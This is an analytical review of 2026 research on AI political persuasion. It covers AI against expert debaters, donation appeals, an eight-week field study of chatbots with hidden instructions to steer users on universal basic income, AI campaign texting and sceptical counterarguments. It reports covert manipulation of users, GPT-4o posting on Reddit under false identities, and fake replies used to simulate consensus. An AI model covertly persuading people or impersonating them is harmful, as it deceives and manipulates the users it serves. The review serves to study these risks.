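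Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of factual claims it could make, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limits. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because coached debaters matched the limited AI's persuasiveness with fewer than half as many claims and in fewer turns (4.7 against 6.4). Coaching raised their count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made only about five per conversation afterwards, so each of their claims may have been more persuasive than the AI's.

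### Donations and the return to old opinions

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised funds for. After the conversation, each participant could donate some or all of a £1 bonus. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than a control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more.

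The AI's effect was therefore more than three times as large as the canvassers'. That doesn't mean it raised three times as much money in total, because people in the control group also gave. The figure for canvassers is uncertain, with an interval from 1.5p to 11.6p. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, the paper's first version put the AI's lead at 10.8p instead of 14.7p and described the AI as nearly three times as effective.

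In September 2026, the team surveyed participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Only the AI's remaining effect was statistically significant. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

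An effect of 1.9 points is notable so long after a single conversation. But a campaign that spoke to voters in spring would keep only about a seventh of its initial effect by the end of the year. To get most of the benefit, it would have to reach people shortly before they vote.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in much more ordinary conditions. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice features, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After about four weeks, the team randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

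- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the ordinary chatbot.
- The overt group (632 people) used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

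The chatbot had hidden instructions to raise UBI only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The team chose UBI because few people have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday questions. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned. The team then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention, but the chatbot had raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

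Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The team also treated one survey question as a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion shifted that vote by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the overt conversation shifted it by about 21 points.

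The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by about 0.12 to 0.13 points on five-point scales. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages during the study as the control group.

Some features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. Participants were paid to chat, and the team expects smaller effects on a divisive issue or in a prominent election. Other features may have made it harder. The team deliberately kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to persuade, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive content. The sample was also unusual, because the team sent nearly five million invitations and only 4,423 people enrolled.

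### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Limited exposure explains only part of the gap between 0.36 and 0.034. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. If these people had moved as far as the overt group, the average effect would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations,

about five times the actual result. Dividing the actual effect by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for the people the argument reached. Exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of about five to explain.

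The most obvious remaining cause is the amount of persuasion. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned UBI totaled 54 words, while the overt chatbot wrote 212 words about it in a conversation that was entirely an argument about UBI. Having persuasive conversations more often did not seem to help. The third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most opportunities to bring up UBI averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the lowest third, but were no more persuaded. However, that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful gain from repetition.

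Timing also favoured the overt conversation. The overt group answered the survey immediately after the argument, while many in the covert group had last seen UBI mentioned days or weeks earlier. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. Who was in this subgroup depended on people's own chats, so the comparison is only suggestive.

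An earlier test on the same platform supports both explanations. The team paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to defend social media's effect on mental health with some users and to be balanced with others. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, so hidden instructions can work when people discuss the subject. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine. If the overt UBI effect faded similarly, the gap would be much smaller than tenfold after a few weeks. The team dropped a planned follow-up survey that could have tested this.

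On the platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A covert chatbot would therefore have had even fewer chances to persuade people on the issues that divide voters most. An operator who raised these issues more often would be easier to detect.

Finally, neither study included much competing persuasion. In the expert experiments, participants heard from one persuader at a time. UBI has received little attention from elected officials, so participants probably encountered few other arguments about it during the eight weeks. In an election, voters may hear the opposing case the same day, perhaps from another chatbot.

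### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns are already using AI in a medium much like the one in the expert experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, describes chatbots that can text thousands of voters a day. The chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI", Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them.

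One supplier, Convos, builds each chatbot from a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points (Deseret News, 2026). *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reported in July that such bots also collect voters' concerns to shape later campaign messages. Convos worked with 10 campaigns the year before and was aiming for more than 100. By July it had reached about half that target.

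This is good evidence of uptake but weak evidence of persuasion. The suppliers have an interest in describing the technology as successful, and even their figures show that few people take part. A partner at another texting company told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% responded.

Political texts are so common that many voters have begun to ignore them, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. A company founder in the article says some people are more willing to reply when they know they are texting an AI, but this evidence is anecdotal.

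The number of voters a campaign persuades depends on how many respond. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% respond, and the conversations win over 21 of every 100 respondents, as the overt conversation about UBI did. The campaign would gain roughly 3,600 supporters, or 0.36% of those texted. With a 10% response rate, it would gain 21,000. Both figures are high estimates, since opinions about candidates are probably harder to change than opinions about UBI, and much of the effect would fade before election day.

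### The case for scepticism

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the social effects of AI, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI makes the conversation very cheap, but these figures also include the cost of finding voters and getting them to reply, so the total falls by only a quarter to a half.

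Tadepalli goes further and concludes, mainly from the midterms, that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If Republican AI messages had won over voters late in the campaign, one would expect the polls to have overestimated Democrats instead.

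The election result is weak evidence about the kind of AI persuasion in these experiments. Only a few campaigns used chatbots to text voters, and adverts made with AI don't involve a conversation. Polls that were wrong by four points also couldn't detect an effect of a few tenths of a point. The low response rates are better evidence for Tadepalli's argument, because they show directly that most people never enter the kind of conversation in which AI is persuasive.

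In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026), another sceptic, rates AI persuasion in general as somewhere between an average person and an average professional. Linch notes that giving away part of a £1 bonus may have little to do with larger donations. The rating partly reflects a broader definition of persuasion that includes attracting attention and building relationships. An AI could be better than experts at arguing with a willing listener and still be poor at persuasion in this broader sense.

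Linch also describes AI that seems to have persuaded people outside a paid study. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and it ranked at about the 98th percentile of users. Its comments competed with those of real people, and some of its accounts used false identities, including that of a rape victim. A real propagandist would have no ethical objection to such lies. However, the forum's members had asked for counterarguments, so the experiment avoided the problem of getting people's attention.

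### Small effects, hidden campaigns and other aims

Small effects can still decide close contests, a point Velez and colleagues make about their own result. In the example of the million texts, a gain of 3,600 votes would change the outcome of a race decided by 3,000. But the campaign would need to know which race would be that close, and its opponent could use the same tools. This argument is strongest when only one side has a capable system or a way to reach voters.

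Another reply is that observers may miss successful covert campaigns, since most known campaigns used monitored services or made careless mistakes. That possibility isn't evidence of success, and how well a campaign can hide depends on its method. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect a slanted public chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions. Private messages from fake accounts would be much harder to find.

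Propaganda can also succeed without converting anyone, by getting existing supporters to act, frightening opponents into silence or making a fringe view look popular. Some foreign operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, which Tadepalli treats as a sign of failure. The operators may have had no audience, but fake replies are also a standard way to simulate agreement. If those replies discouraged someone from speaking up, a survey of whether readers changed their minds would miss that effect.

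The existing experiments are a poor guide to these other aims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got people to act, and information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action. The donation experiment measured an action, but a small and friendly one. Neither 2026 study measured intimidation or the appearance of consensus. The small effect of covert persuasion on attitudes to UBI is therefore not very reassuring about campaigns with these aims, such as the Chinese operations against dissidents.

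### What follows for tailored messages

Neither study tested tailoring as a separate factor. In the expert experiments, the AI could respond to what people wrote, but the experiments didn't compare an AI that had a profile of the person with one that didn't. In the field experiment, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view and fitted its remarks to the conversation. Participants could also import their preferences from another AI service. But the experiment didn't include a generic version of the covert message, so the result doesn't show whether any of this made the message more persuasive.

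The expert experiments suggest one reason why profiles might add little to a long conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that making many claims may work because it raises the chance of including an argument that a particular person finds convincing. In the town voting on a water-treatment plant, a chatbot with time to mention the bills, the lorries and the river does not need a profile showing whether the voter is a pensioner, a parent or an angler. A 50-word text message has room for only one of these arguments, so choosing the right one could matter more. The AI had no advantage over coached debaters at that length, which is another reason not to apply its overall lead to short tailored posts.

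Tailoring might also help by getting more people to reply. In the UK conversation experiments, tailoring added 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5. If 1.7% of people respond to a campaign's texts, generic conversations would move the average recipient by about 0.14 points, and tailored ones by about 0.15. But if a tailored opening message doubled the response rate to 3.4%, the average effect would be 0.29 points even with generic conversations.

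The persuasion experiments could not detect this benefit because they paid participants to read the messages or take part in the conversations. Campaigns could test it by randomly sending some voters a tailored opening text and others a generic one, then counting the replies, which are easier to measure than changes of opinion.
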